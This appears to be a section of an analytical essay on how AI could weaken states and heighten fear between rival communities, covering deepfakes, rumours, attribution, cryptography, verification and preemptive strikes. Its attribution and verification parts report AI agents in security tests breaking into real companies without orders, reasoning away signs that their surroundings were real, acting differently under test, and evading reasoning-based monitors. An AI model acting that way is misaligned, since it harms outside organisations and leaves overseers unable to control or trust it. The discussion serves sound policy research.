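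In the earlier model of spreading doubt, proof that a report was false helped only if each community believed that the other had accepted the proof. AI might make such proof much easier to find without making anyone more willing to believe it.

### What happened

Fakes that are cheap to make can mislead people directly. Once convincing fakes are common, a guilty party can also more easily dismiss true evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend.

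In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript, while in the other three everyone read about them. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, and others saw a claim that the story was fake. The claim either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed the politician's opponents.

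Falsely calling written reports of a scandal fake increased support for the politician. The claim about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the claim that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21, which political psychologists would consider small to medium effects. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read that it was fake. Even people from the opposing party became less hostile.

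The lie made no detectable difference against video in three of four tests. In the other test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest this may be because more people had heard of deepfakes by then (92 percent, up from 78 percent in early 2021), or because an election had just sharpened party loyalties.

It is unclear how much of the dividend depends on new technology. In the experiment that compared different responses, claiming that a story was fake worked better than apologising but not significantly better than simply denying it, which politicians have always been able to do. People's trust in the media was also about the same whether the politician claimed the story was fake or stayed silent.

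These results are only a rough guide to what would happen between frightened communities. The experiments involved an embarrassing remark by a retired politician, which put no one's family in danger. Most participants had also probably never seen a convincing fake video, since good video generators became widely available only after the experiments ended. If people come to view video the way they view text, the protection it gave in 2021 may disappear.

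A lie can worsen a conflict even if only the liar's own side believes it. Suppose the video of the burning barn is real, but the commander whose men appear in it tells his community that it is fake. If the community believes him, it will see any retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

Videos become weaker evidence as they get easier to fake. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that their neighbours burned a barn. If the neighbours did it, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of it would appear. If they didn't, there is a 1 percent chance that somebody would fake one. A person who sees a video should then raise the estimate to 85 percent. If the chance of a fake rises from 1 percent to 25 percent, the same video should raise the estimate only to 18 percent.

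People who know how common fakes are should be harder to frighten with a fake video, but also harder to convince with a real one. The most dangerous period may come before they adjust, when fakes are common but people still treat each one as real. They may also adjust unevenly, doubting videos of their own side's crimes but not videos of their neighbours' crimes.

### Fakes in recent conflicts

Synthetic media have already reached large audiences in wartime. In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were attacking each other with missiles and drones, a doctored video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Hundreds of thousands of people watched it, and some Indian news outlets took it to be real. During the war between Israel and Iran the following month, people shared AI-generated scenes of ruined Israeli cities and Iranian military strength. The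 BBC counted more than 100 million views across the three most popular fakes.

Neither episode shows that a fake caused violence. The governments were already fighting when these videos spread, and we can't tell from view counts who believed a video or acted on it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that synthetic media could damage the trust that governments need to communicate in a crisis, but they don't document cases in which this happened.

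A closer case occurred earlier in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had been out of sight after a stroke. The government released a video to show that he was recovering, and opponents suggested that it was a deepfake. Nobody ever showed that it was, but according to Schiff and colleagues, the allegation helped to provoke an unsuccessful military coup in January 2019.

Crude deception can also contribute to killing. In 2018, mobs in India killed more than twenty people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One of the most widely shared clips came from a Pakistani child-safety film, but somebody had cut off the ending, which explained what the film was. AI would have added little to that deception. AI matters more when no suitable footage exists or a forger wants a particular person to appear to give an order.

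AI can also help establish what happened. Software can compare a clip with millions of older ones to see whether someone has reused it, match hills and buildings to satellite images, and check whether shadows fit the time of day. Someone faking a massacre may have to forge dozens of consistent recordings from different phones, as well as the satellite image of the burned houses. In the essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond concludes that AI is making the world "radically less opaque" overall, though deepfakes are a growing concern.

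He may be right about how much information people can extract from the world. But a village may act days before an analyst in a distant capital establishes the truth, and the analyst's finding cannot undo what the village did. Even a timely finding helps only if the village trusts the analyst.

### Who believes rumours

Most people in a conflict hear about events from each other, so it matters why they believe some stories and not others. Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017), in *Rumor Has It*, surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines with active insurgencies. Belief in rumours varied widely, depending on people's worldview, how threatened they felt and their prior exposure. Greenhill and Oppenheim found no evidence that education, income, age or gender made a difference.

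AI could affect exposure to rumours most directly, since one person with a language model can turn the same story into hundreds of slightly different messages in the local dialect that seem to come from different people. It can do less to change people's lifelong worldviews. The importance of threat is more troubling for the theory of the security dilemma, because communities that are already afraid believe rumours most easily, and believing a rumour is likely to frighten them more.

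The result on education suggests that schooling alone will not protect people from false stories, although training in how to check them might help. People who believed rumours more readily were more likely to think that the conflict around them could not end. Greenhill and Oppenheim suggest that rumours can therefore make wars harder to settle as well as easier to start. However, their survey shows only a correlation, and losing hope of peace may instead make people readier to believe bad news.

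*How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (2020), which draws on the war in Syria, argues that civilians find new information harder to judge when elites compete to define what the conflict is about. Civilians can cope by relying on direct experience. "I did not believe what I could not see," a refugee from Damascus said in an interview that opens *Truth Discernment and Personal Exposure in the Syrian Civil War*.

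AI does not weaken this rule for people who can walk to the barn and look. But the rule doesn't help relatives in the capital or abroad, who see only the video and may be sending money for weapons. Fakes are therefore likely to influence people far from an event more than those who live nearby, unless fighting or roadblocks stop the neighbours from looking.

### Who did it

Investigators normally identify an attacker by tracing the weapon, the route or the computer back to a person, then asking who gave the orders. If an AI agent carried out the attack, they may trace it correctly and find that nobody ordered it.

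In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models entered outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The tests were fictional exercises, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Nobody had told the models to attack the organisations they entered. In one incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

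Like Anthropic, OpenAI has had this problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

A similar mistake could happen in the province if one community's defence committee used an agent to test its own network and the agent broke into the other community's clinic. Investigators would correctly trace the intrusion to the committee's computers. The committee's chairman would truthfully say that he never ordered it, but his denial would be weak evidence because a guilty chairman would say the same. Posen's small bands already allowed leaders to deny responsibility for raids. An agent adds the possibility that nobody wanted the attack, which the victims may find even harder to believe.

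Finding out why an agent acted is also difficult. On 30 July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It then re-ran parts of the records with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards ignoring signs that their surroundings were real, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what it said.

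The company needed weeks to reach this conclusion even though it had the models and detailed logs of what they had done. A community that has just lost its clinic's records would have neither the models nor such logs, and might not have weeks to investigate. If the attacker used an open-weight model, there may be no developer with logs of the attack, and identifying the model would reveal little about who used it because anyone could have downloaded it.

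The incidents don't show that agents often attack people without orders. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into something, and they lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents or tried to hide their actions.

The same assessment shows how AI can help with attribution. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million and used its own model to review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged, which was more than any team of people could have read. But AI tools can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, those that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the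 reasoning led them to treat the events as a simulation.

AI probably helps investigators more than attackers when the attack is physical. Cameras that recognise a face or a way of walking could identify the men at the barn even if they wore masks. This would make reprisals against whole villages harder to excuse, since the police would know whom to arrest. But if only one community's officers run the cameras, the other community may see each match as an accusation by its rivals.

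### Whether a message is genuine

Hearing a neighbouring group's leader on the phone used to be fairly good evidence that he was the one speaking. Software can now imitate a voice from a short recording, so a forger could call a militia in its commander's voice and say that the attack has begun.

Digital signatures can prevent forgers from impersonating a leader, without anyone having to recognise a fake. The leader keeps a large number, called the private key, secret and publishes a mathematically related number, called the public key. His phone uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but would need an impossibly long time to work out the private key. A forger who can imitate the leader's voice convincingly still can't sign a message without that key.

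A valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed the message. The message may still be a lie, or the signer may have stolen the phone that holds the key. People also need to know that the public key belongs to the supposed sender. Governments and large companies often vouch for keys, but two leaders who expect trouble could exchange them in person while they are still on speaking terms. Trust based on such an exchange is one of the few kinds that could survive the collapse of a state without outside help, as long as the mathematics behind the signatures is sound.

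In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed. The companies said that they were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and should resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

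The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses would let an attacker forge signatures or only read secret messages, or how much an attack would cost. The companies are withholding their methods for good reason, but as a result everyone else has to take their reassurance on trust.

The discovery has some independent confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it new and valid and says it concerns algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thinks it will remain "the domain of national security".

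If he is right, neither of two rival communities is likely to break the other's codes without outside help, but they might have to worry about a foreign patron with that ability. A government that could forge one leader's messages could start a fight between groups that were both trying to avoid it, though no public evidence shows that these weaknesses would make such forgery possible.

Better protection is available, but it will not reach everyone at once. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. A village that relies on old phones will wait longer. Encrypting traffic and signing messages are separate tasks, so the British figure doesn't measure how many signatures are safe.

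The announcements caused alarm even without an attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. The American authorities had said that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while urging operators of the most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to new standards. Both messages can be sensible, but a frightened person may hear only that the codes are broken. In a tense province, a rumour that the codes are broken could lead people to dismiss a genuine signed message, and give a leader who regrets a signed promise an excuse to disown it.

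Newer schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, published in July, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. No working system depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI could hardly have become good at finding such attacks at a better time, because engineers are still choosing the methods that will replace the old ones. In the best case, the methods that survive such attacks will deserve more confidence than their predecessors. Green added "hopefully" because AI might also undermine all the hard problems on which such methods depend.

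### Whether a promise is being kept

If a community promises to give up its 100 rifles, an inspector can count them into a shipping container and lock it. If ten are missing, the inspector knows roughly how dangerous the community still is. Replacing the other ninety would take time and money, and somebody might notice.

Software is different because a community that deletes 99 of its 100 copies of an AI model gives up almost nothing. It can copy the last one again in minutes. That copy could be on a drive in somebody's pocket, and no inspector can prove that it doesn't exist. Finding a copy doesn't show that anyone has broken a promise either, because the same model may both answer farmers' questions and search for security flaws in a neighbour's network.

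Many proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on hardware because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches that states could combine. They include security features inside the chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, and arrangements that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Because the approaches overlap, a state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested.

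Researchers have also suggested that inspectors could re-run randomly chosen parts of the work a data centre says it has done, to see whether the results match. They would not need to check much, because if 1 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But sampling can't reveal work on chips that nobody declared, so inspectors still need to know where the chips are.

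These methods could help states monitor each other and large AI companies. They would do little for the two communities, because either could run an open-weight model on a few ordinary machines. An agreement between governments might help such groups indirectly by limiting which models anyone releases.

Promises about how an AI system will behave are even harder to verify. If one community promises that its drones will never fire across the river, its neighbours could ask to test them, but AI systems may act differently in a test. Anthropic's checks before release did not warn it of misbehaviour as serious as what it later found. When it recreated part of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious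 about what the results implied for the real world.

Anthropic's response to the incidents is also a small example of outside verification. It signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate for at least eight weeks. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Anthropic has also called for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But it chose its own inspector and agreed the terms, so a suspicious rival would not accept the investigation as proof. Its incomplete first search is another warning to inspectors that an omission from a party's declaration may be an honest mistake.

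AI could make some promises easier to verify. In principle, both communities could let a jointly approved AI system examine their armouries and plans, report only whether each was keeping to the agreement, and then erase the data it had collected. It would do the job of the provincial governor who knew where both sides kept their rifles. But both communities would need to trust that nobody had tampered with the system and that it could not leak information, and few villages have anyone who could check. Simpler tools, such as software that counts vehicles in satellite images, are more readily available and could help ceasefire monitors.

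### What happened with mobile phones

Mobile phones are a useful comparison with AI because governments, rebels and civilians all gained this new way to share information at about the same time. Two careful studies of how phones affected violence reached opposite results.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into squares of 55 by 55 kilometres and found that organised violence was more likely in squares with phone coverage. Because violence might influence where companies build, they also predicted coverage from differences in regulation and competition between countries, and followed the same squares over three years. The result held with both methods. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, put this effect at an increase of 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the chance of a recorded conflict event in a square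 during the following year.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach think phones help armed groups to organise. Rebels take great risks for a victory that would benefit everyone, so each has reason to leave the fighting to others. Phones let leaders keep in touch with their fighters and notice who is shirking. They also let scattered units coordinate the timing of their attacks and retreats, in places where many people had never had a phone before.

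Shapiro and Weidmann found the reverse in Iraq when they compared the growth of the mobile phone network from 2004 to 2009 with records of insurgent attacks. When a new tower brought coverage to an area that had lacked it, violence fell by about 40 percent of the average level in such areas. Roadside bombings also fell sharply, although insurgents could use phones to set off the bombs. Towers that only added capacity where there was already a signal had no such effect, so it is less likely that something else explains the fall.

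Their explanation is that insurgents depend on civilians keeping quiet. With a phone, people could report a bomb from home instead of going to the police station, where neighbours might see them. American and Iraqi forces could also track phones and listen to calls to target particular insurgents and harm fewer bystanders. That gave civilians less reason to protect the insurgents.

The results may differ because some governments were better able to use the information phones provided. Iraq's government had the help of American forces that could intercept calls and act on a tip within hours. Many African governments had no comparable means, and Pierskalla and Hollenbach also question how easily African states could use phones for surveillance. On this view, phones help both the state and the rebels everywhere, and the outcome depends on which side can do more with them.

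Part of the difference may also come from how researchers count violence. The African data rely heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an attack if witnesses have phones, so some of the increase may be in reporting rather than in violence. Shapiro and Weidmann calculated that this bias would have to be large to explain the entire African result, but they thought the real effect was probably much smaller than the estimate. Bailard (2015) looked at ethnic groups instead of squares on a map and found mixed support for the two mechanisms that might link phones to conflict, so nobody has settled how the African effect works.

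Armed groups also disagreed about whether phones helped them. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain them. The Taliban ordered companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call in tips. If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, the Iraqi insurgents were protecting a technology that hurt them. Groups may similarly misjudge who benefits from AI, and that mistake could affect whether they fight.

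AI could strengthen both effects. It can translate and sort thousands of tips, find the ones that agree with each other and compare them with camera footage. It can also generate false tips. Suppose a tip line gets 100 calls a day, of which 60 are true, and the police can check 50. They will find about 30 true reports. If somebody uses AI to add 900 false calls that sound just as convincing, they will find about three. Software might filter out some of the false calls, but it could also discard true ones from people who are frightened or speak an unusual dialect.

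The Iraqi result also depended on whom people could call. The occupation authority set up a national tip line in 2003, and American soldiers in many areas handed out its number or similar ones. A Sunni who was afraid of the new Iraqi police could warn someone else. If a government runs such a line alone in a province where one community thinks the other controls the police, it can expect fewer calls from the people it most needs to hear from.

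## From weaker states to preemptive arming: the argument premise by premise

Evidence that AI can weaken a state does not show that it will turn neighbours against each other. To get from one to the other, an argument needs five premises:

1. AI reduces the state's control of force relative to the groups it has to restrain, or makes people less willing to accept its account of events.
2. The change is large, and faster than people and institutions can adapt.
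3. There are groups that can act together and are afraid of each other.
4. The new weapons and tools give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and nobody can tell them from defensive ones.
5. Nobody else protects the groups in the state's place.

Published authors argue for several of these premises separately, but combining them into a prediction about rival communities is mostly inference. The conclusion is less certain than any single premise because it requires all five. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true in a given country, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent. The premises are probably correlated, since a state that can't control its provinces is also slow to adapt to new technology, so the combined chance would be higher.

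### How far and how fast the state weakens

Bullock and colleagues argue for the first premise, warning of an "absent Leviathan". Fearon supports it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects AGI's most worrying effects on national security to come from individuals and small groups. They could use AGI to develop biological and chemical weapons, or to run influence campaigns that spread distrust until governments and societies can no longer act effectively. He adds that new media are already having this effect without much help from AI.

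One objection to this premise is that the state gets the same technology, and usually more of it. Bullock and colleagues take the danger of a despotic state as seriously as that of a weakened one, and a despotic state could easily stop two villages from fighting. The premise is therefore most plausible where the state was already weak. It is also more plausible for the state's credibility than for its force, because a government can buy drones more easily than it can regain people's trust.

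The falling cost of AI is the best evidence that the change is fast. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given standard has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, it would fall about 4,000-fold in the eight years a police force might keep its computers. Few militias will train their own models, but the trend makes it cheaper for developers to build a model that matches an older one and release it openly.

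However, new capabilities usually take a long time to come into widespread use. Bullock and colleagues point out that organisations have to fit AI into their old systems and find people who can run it. Similarly, Fearon notes that an army's design for a drone swarm, however brilliant, has to pass through factories and thousands of small decisions. A militia would face many of the same delays.

The delays are shorter for attacks that need only software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to adapt, notes that defenders have to look for every flaw because an attacker can use any they miss. If a clinic's network has 20 flaws and its staff have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, they have a 64 percent chance of missing at least one. So the change may already be fast enough to matter for cyberattacks and fakes, but there is much less evidence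 of a sudden change in groups' ability to take and hold villages.

### Communities, gangs and lone attackers

Even a state collapse like Albania's may not turn two communities against each other if they have no history of massacres, and AI does not create that history. Influence campaigns might frighten people who had felt safe, but Fearon's argument is about distrust throughout society and does not show that the distrust would follow ethnic lines.

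AI may also reduce the importance of the group cohesion that Posen thought decisive. If drones and AI agents replaced much of the infantry, a community's strength would depend less on how many of its young men would risk their lives and more on its money, electricity and engineers. A mass commemoration would then alarm its neighbours less, but they would also lose one of the few visible signs of its strength. Posen made this argument only about nuclear weapons, so applying it to AI is an inference.

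If a few people with machines can do what used to take a mobilised community, they may not represent a group. Fearon discusses this danger as terrorism, and expects it to come from individuals, non-state groups and "groups ambiguously connected with states". A lone attacker is a policing problem, and explaining one does not require a theory of ethnic conflict.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is ready to kill members of the other community. In a community of 50,000, that is five people, too few for a raid that takes thirty. If AI and cheap drones let three people carry out a raid, five are enough. Posen treated the rapid appearance of organised bands as a sign of trouble, but a band of three might give no warning. Kempkey and colleagues argue that planning an attack with AI combines the adaptability of human guidance with the secrecy of working alone.

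Still, five people cannot fight a war on behalf of 50,000. An attack leads to conflict between groups only if the victims blame the attackers' whole community and both communities can organise to fight. The objection is therefore right about most of the attacks AI might make possible, which will remain crime or terrorism. AI could reduce the cohesion a group needs to launch the first attack much more than the cohesion it needs to fight a war.

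### Who gains by striking first

The claim that nobody can tell offensive AI from defensive AI has strong support. Posen said the same of infantry, but a community could at least count its neighbour's men. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rivals are likely to disagree about who is stronger.

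In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, and that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the smaller-scale example of tools that find software flaws, which can help defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. A community that buys such a tool to protect its clinic could also use it to look for a way into its neighbour's clinic.

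The premise that AI gives an advantage to whoever attacks first is much less certain. According to the same report, AI can shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways, and one study suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. Fearon guesses that defenders would benefit in fights over territory, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting can find them. He notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region with an Armenian population, but also helped Ukraine hold off Russia.

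Surprise matters more in cyberattacks. A hidden way into a neighbour's network is useful only until the neighbour finds it, which is a reason to use it early. But according to Fearon, if each side suspects that the other has broken into its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. He thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides are about equally vulnerable. If one side could remove its rival's intrusions and disable the rival's communications at the same time, it would have more reason to attack.

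Leaders may also act on an advantage that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a technology. Rendall and colleagues likewise think even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. Militias with few engineers would be easy to mislead about what their neighbours could do.

It is therefore well established that communities would struggle to recognise each other's preparations as defensive. The premise's other claim, that striking first brings an advantage, is less well established. It is most plausible for digital attacks, which cannot by themselves drive anyone out of a village.

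### Would mutual vulnerability keep the peace?

If each community could wreck the other's water supply, perhaps neither would dare to attack. Posen made an exception for nuclear weapons partly for this reason, and AI might seem to warrant one too. Fearon, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, explains that a nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, and that the enemy cannot reliably prevent this. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of destruction.

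A cyberattack can also hurt people without defeating their fighters, but it makes a poor deterrent because, unlike a missile, it is hard to display without helping the target defend against it. If a community proves that it has broken into its neighbour's waterworks, the neighbour learns what to repair.

Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. Suppose an attacker would gain 3 from an attack and lose 10 from retaliation. If the victim is certain to identify the attacker, the loss exceeds the gain, but if the chance of identification is 20 percent, the expected loss is only 2 and the attacker still benefits. Mueller sees the same problem between states, where covert sabotage weakens any threat of retaliation.

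Drones would be a better deterrent, because a community could display a few and hide the rest in dozens of barns, where no surprise attack would destroy them all. But even nuclear deterrence depended on more than the weapons. Kempkey and colleagues point out that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the superpowers. They attribute this partly to well-established channels of communication, shared red lines and having hours to decide. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and somebody had to assess each one.

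Two communities with new weapons would have little of this experience. Mutual vulnerability would probably discourage open attacks between them, but it would do much less to prevent anonymous ones.

### Depots, islands and windows of opportunity

Posen set most technology aside, so applying the rest of his variables to AI is inference. They do not all point towards more conflict.

Communities have less reason to race for an open-weight model than for the rifles in an arms depot, because taking the rifles deprives a neighbour of them, while copying the model doesn't. But as with looted rifles, a community can use the model almost immediately, and an AI agent may supply some of the skill that conscripts once learned in the army.

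Groups would race to acquire things that remain scarce, such as chips, drones, explosives and data. In the province, one target would be the police firearms register. Whoever copied it would know where the neighbours kept their rifles, and the neighbours might not notice the theft.

Settlement patterns would matter less for some purposes. According to the essay in The New Atlantis, small groups in fragile regions will attack infrastructure far from where they operate. With that reach, a group might protect an isolated settlement by threatening the besiegers' power supply instead of launching the fast offensive that Posen described. Posen thought the settlers' relatives might be able to protect them in a similar way if they had nuclear weapons. But rivals could also attack a group that had been safe because it lived apart from them. Which groups could be expelled would still depend largely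 on geography, because clearing a village takes armed people or machines there.

AI's effect on windows of opportunity is mixed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a small lead in AI could grow, because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. A state that was falling behind would then have a reason to act early. But communities mostly use models that others have built, so a community that fell behind could often catch up by downloading a newer model. Posen thought even a fleeting advantage could lead to preventive war, but a militia would have to notice the advantage and organise an attack before it passed.

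AI could also affect the histories that groups tell about each other. Politicians could use it to write a different account of an old massacre for every audience. Posen thought each group had trouble finding out its neighbours' version of history. AI could translate that version, although frightened people may not want to read it.

### When nobody steps in

Outsiders sometimes protect groups that have lost their state, but Posen did not expect them to do so reliably. "Vague humanitarian commitments will not make vulnerable groups feel safe", he wrote, because outsiders rarely have much at stake. Nagorno-Karabakh is a recent example of this unreliability and of the kind of opportunity that Posen had warned about. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the war in Ukraine distracted Russia and signalled that its commitment to Armenia had weakened, and that this enabled Azerbaijan's military operation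 in 2023. Almost all of the region's Armenians then fled.

AI had little to do with that failure, but it might affect future ones by making it harder or easier for outsiders to learn what is happening. Posen suggested that foreign powers could warn a new state not to expect sympathy if it abused a minority and then began losing a war, but he added that they would need a way to detect the abuse. Satellite images and software that sorts them could help, while fake evidence might give a reluctant government an excuse to wait.

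The premise also leaves out the protection that communities provide, since they have ways other than the state to restrain their members and settle disputes. The premise may be true of a particular province at a particular time, but it does not follow generally from a state being weak.

### An attack on the waterworks

Suppose the province belongs to a federation, and its two communities live on opposite banks of a river. The federal police answer to a party that the west bank considers hostile and the east bank considers corrupt, so neither trusts them. Somebody breaks into the control system of the west bank's waterworks and stops the pumps, and several hospital patients die. The intruder could be the east bank's militia, a gang seeking ransom, a foreign government, or an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. The police blame a gang.

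The west bank has to decide whether to strike that night. With the payoffs used earlier, striking is the better choice if it thinks the chance of an attack from the east is above 33 percent. Before the sabotage, it put that chance at 10 percent. It believes that if the east bank were preparing to attack, there was an 80 percent chance it would sabotage the pumps first, and that if it were not, there was a 20 percent chance somebody else would sabotage them. The sabotage therefore raises the west bank's estimate to 31 percent, just below the threshold.

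But the west bank knows that the east bank expects to be blamed. If there is even a 5 percent chance that a peaceful east bank will strike first because it fears reprisals, the total risk rises to 34 percent, and the west bank attacks. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Estimated risk of an attack from the east | Risk above which striking is better | West bank's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
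| Original case | 34% | 33% | Strike |
| Slow erosion | 17% | 33% | Wait |
| Strong defences | 34% | 67% | Wait |
| Trusted investigator clears the east bank | 10% | 33% | Wait |
| Trusted investigator blames the east bank | 81% | 33% | Strike |

If the state has lost control slowly, over many years, the west bank has seen plenty of sabotage that did not lead to an attack. It now thinks there was a 60 percent chance of somebody else stopping the pumps, so it learns less about its neighbours from the incident. Like fake videos, cheap, anonymous attacks may therefore be most dangerous when they are new, because people still assume that only an enemy could be responsible.

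Strong defences work differently, by reducing the harm a group suffers if it waits and is attacked. Suppose that spare pumps and well-placed guards cut the west bank's loss in that case from 10 to 7. The west bank is as suspicious as before, but it can now accept the risk of waiting.

The investigator in the example reaches the right conclusion nine times out of ten, and both sides know this. The investigator has a 65 percent chance of clearing the east bank, which makes an attack much less likely. If the investigator accuses the east bank instead, the west bank becomes almost certain that its neighbours are about to attack, although one in five such accusations is wrong. An investigator can therefore prevent many mistaken wars, but can also start some unless the findings name individuals and somebody can arrest them.

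The numbers are invented, and were chosen to put the west bank close to its threshold so that small changes matter. A bomb at the waterworks could have led to the same reasoning in 1990. AI increases the number of people who could have carried out the attack, and it may make the police's explanation harder to check.

### The rivalry between states

Strategists already discuss a similar danger between governments. If the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could dominate all the others, its rivals would have a motive to attack before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage such a project, and that states can use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the same assumptions that motivate a race make it dangerous. A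 state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, could not see the project, or thought they might win the race themselves.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who feared its lead in AI. They are unsure whether AI could provide a decisive advantage, but they think fear of one might be enough to cause a preventive war. In their model, the rival compares the harm of war now with the greater harm of American domination later. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when it puts the chance of domination above 10 percent.

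Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it to dominate others. Multiplied together, these give a 15 percent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If reassurance halves the last figure, the overall chance falls to 7.5 percent and the rival waits. Patell and Guest therefore think imperfect reassurance could work under realistic uncertainty, although it would probably fail with a rival that was sure the United States would dominate.

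Even imperfect reassurance is difficult. Spending money in advance to show goodwill is weak evidence of it, because an aggressive government would spend the money too for the chance to dominate later. A penalty for breaking a promise works only if it exceeds the gain from breaking it, which could be enormous. A sincere government might also change its mind once it had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem".

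All of this applies to a minority facing a government that will soon have an army, because the difficulty comes from shifting power and promises that nobody can enforce, whether the parties are superpowers or villages. AI capabilities are hard to count here too.

The loss of central authority does not apply to relations between states, because states have never had an authority above them. They have long experience of living without one, and some have nuclear weapons. Fearon points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He expects this kind of protection to survive even if a rival has much better AI. Neither community in the province has comparable protection.

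The two dangers also come from opposite trends. Governments worry that one rival will keep the best AI for itself, while communities in a failing state may have more to fear from AI that anyone can obtain. A large AI project is hard to hide from foreign intelligence services, but a neighbour can download a model without anyone noticing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes using controls built into chips to assure states that other countries' AI projects will not threaten their sovereignty or upset the balance of power. These controls, like other checks on hardware, would do little about open-weight models.

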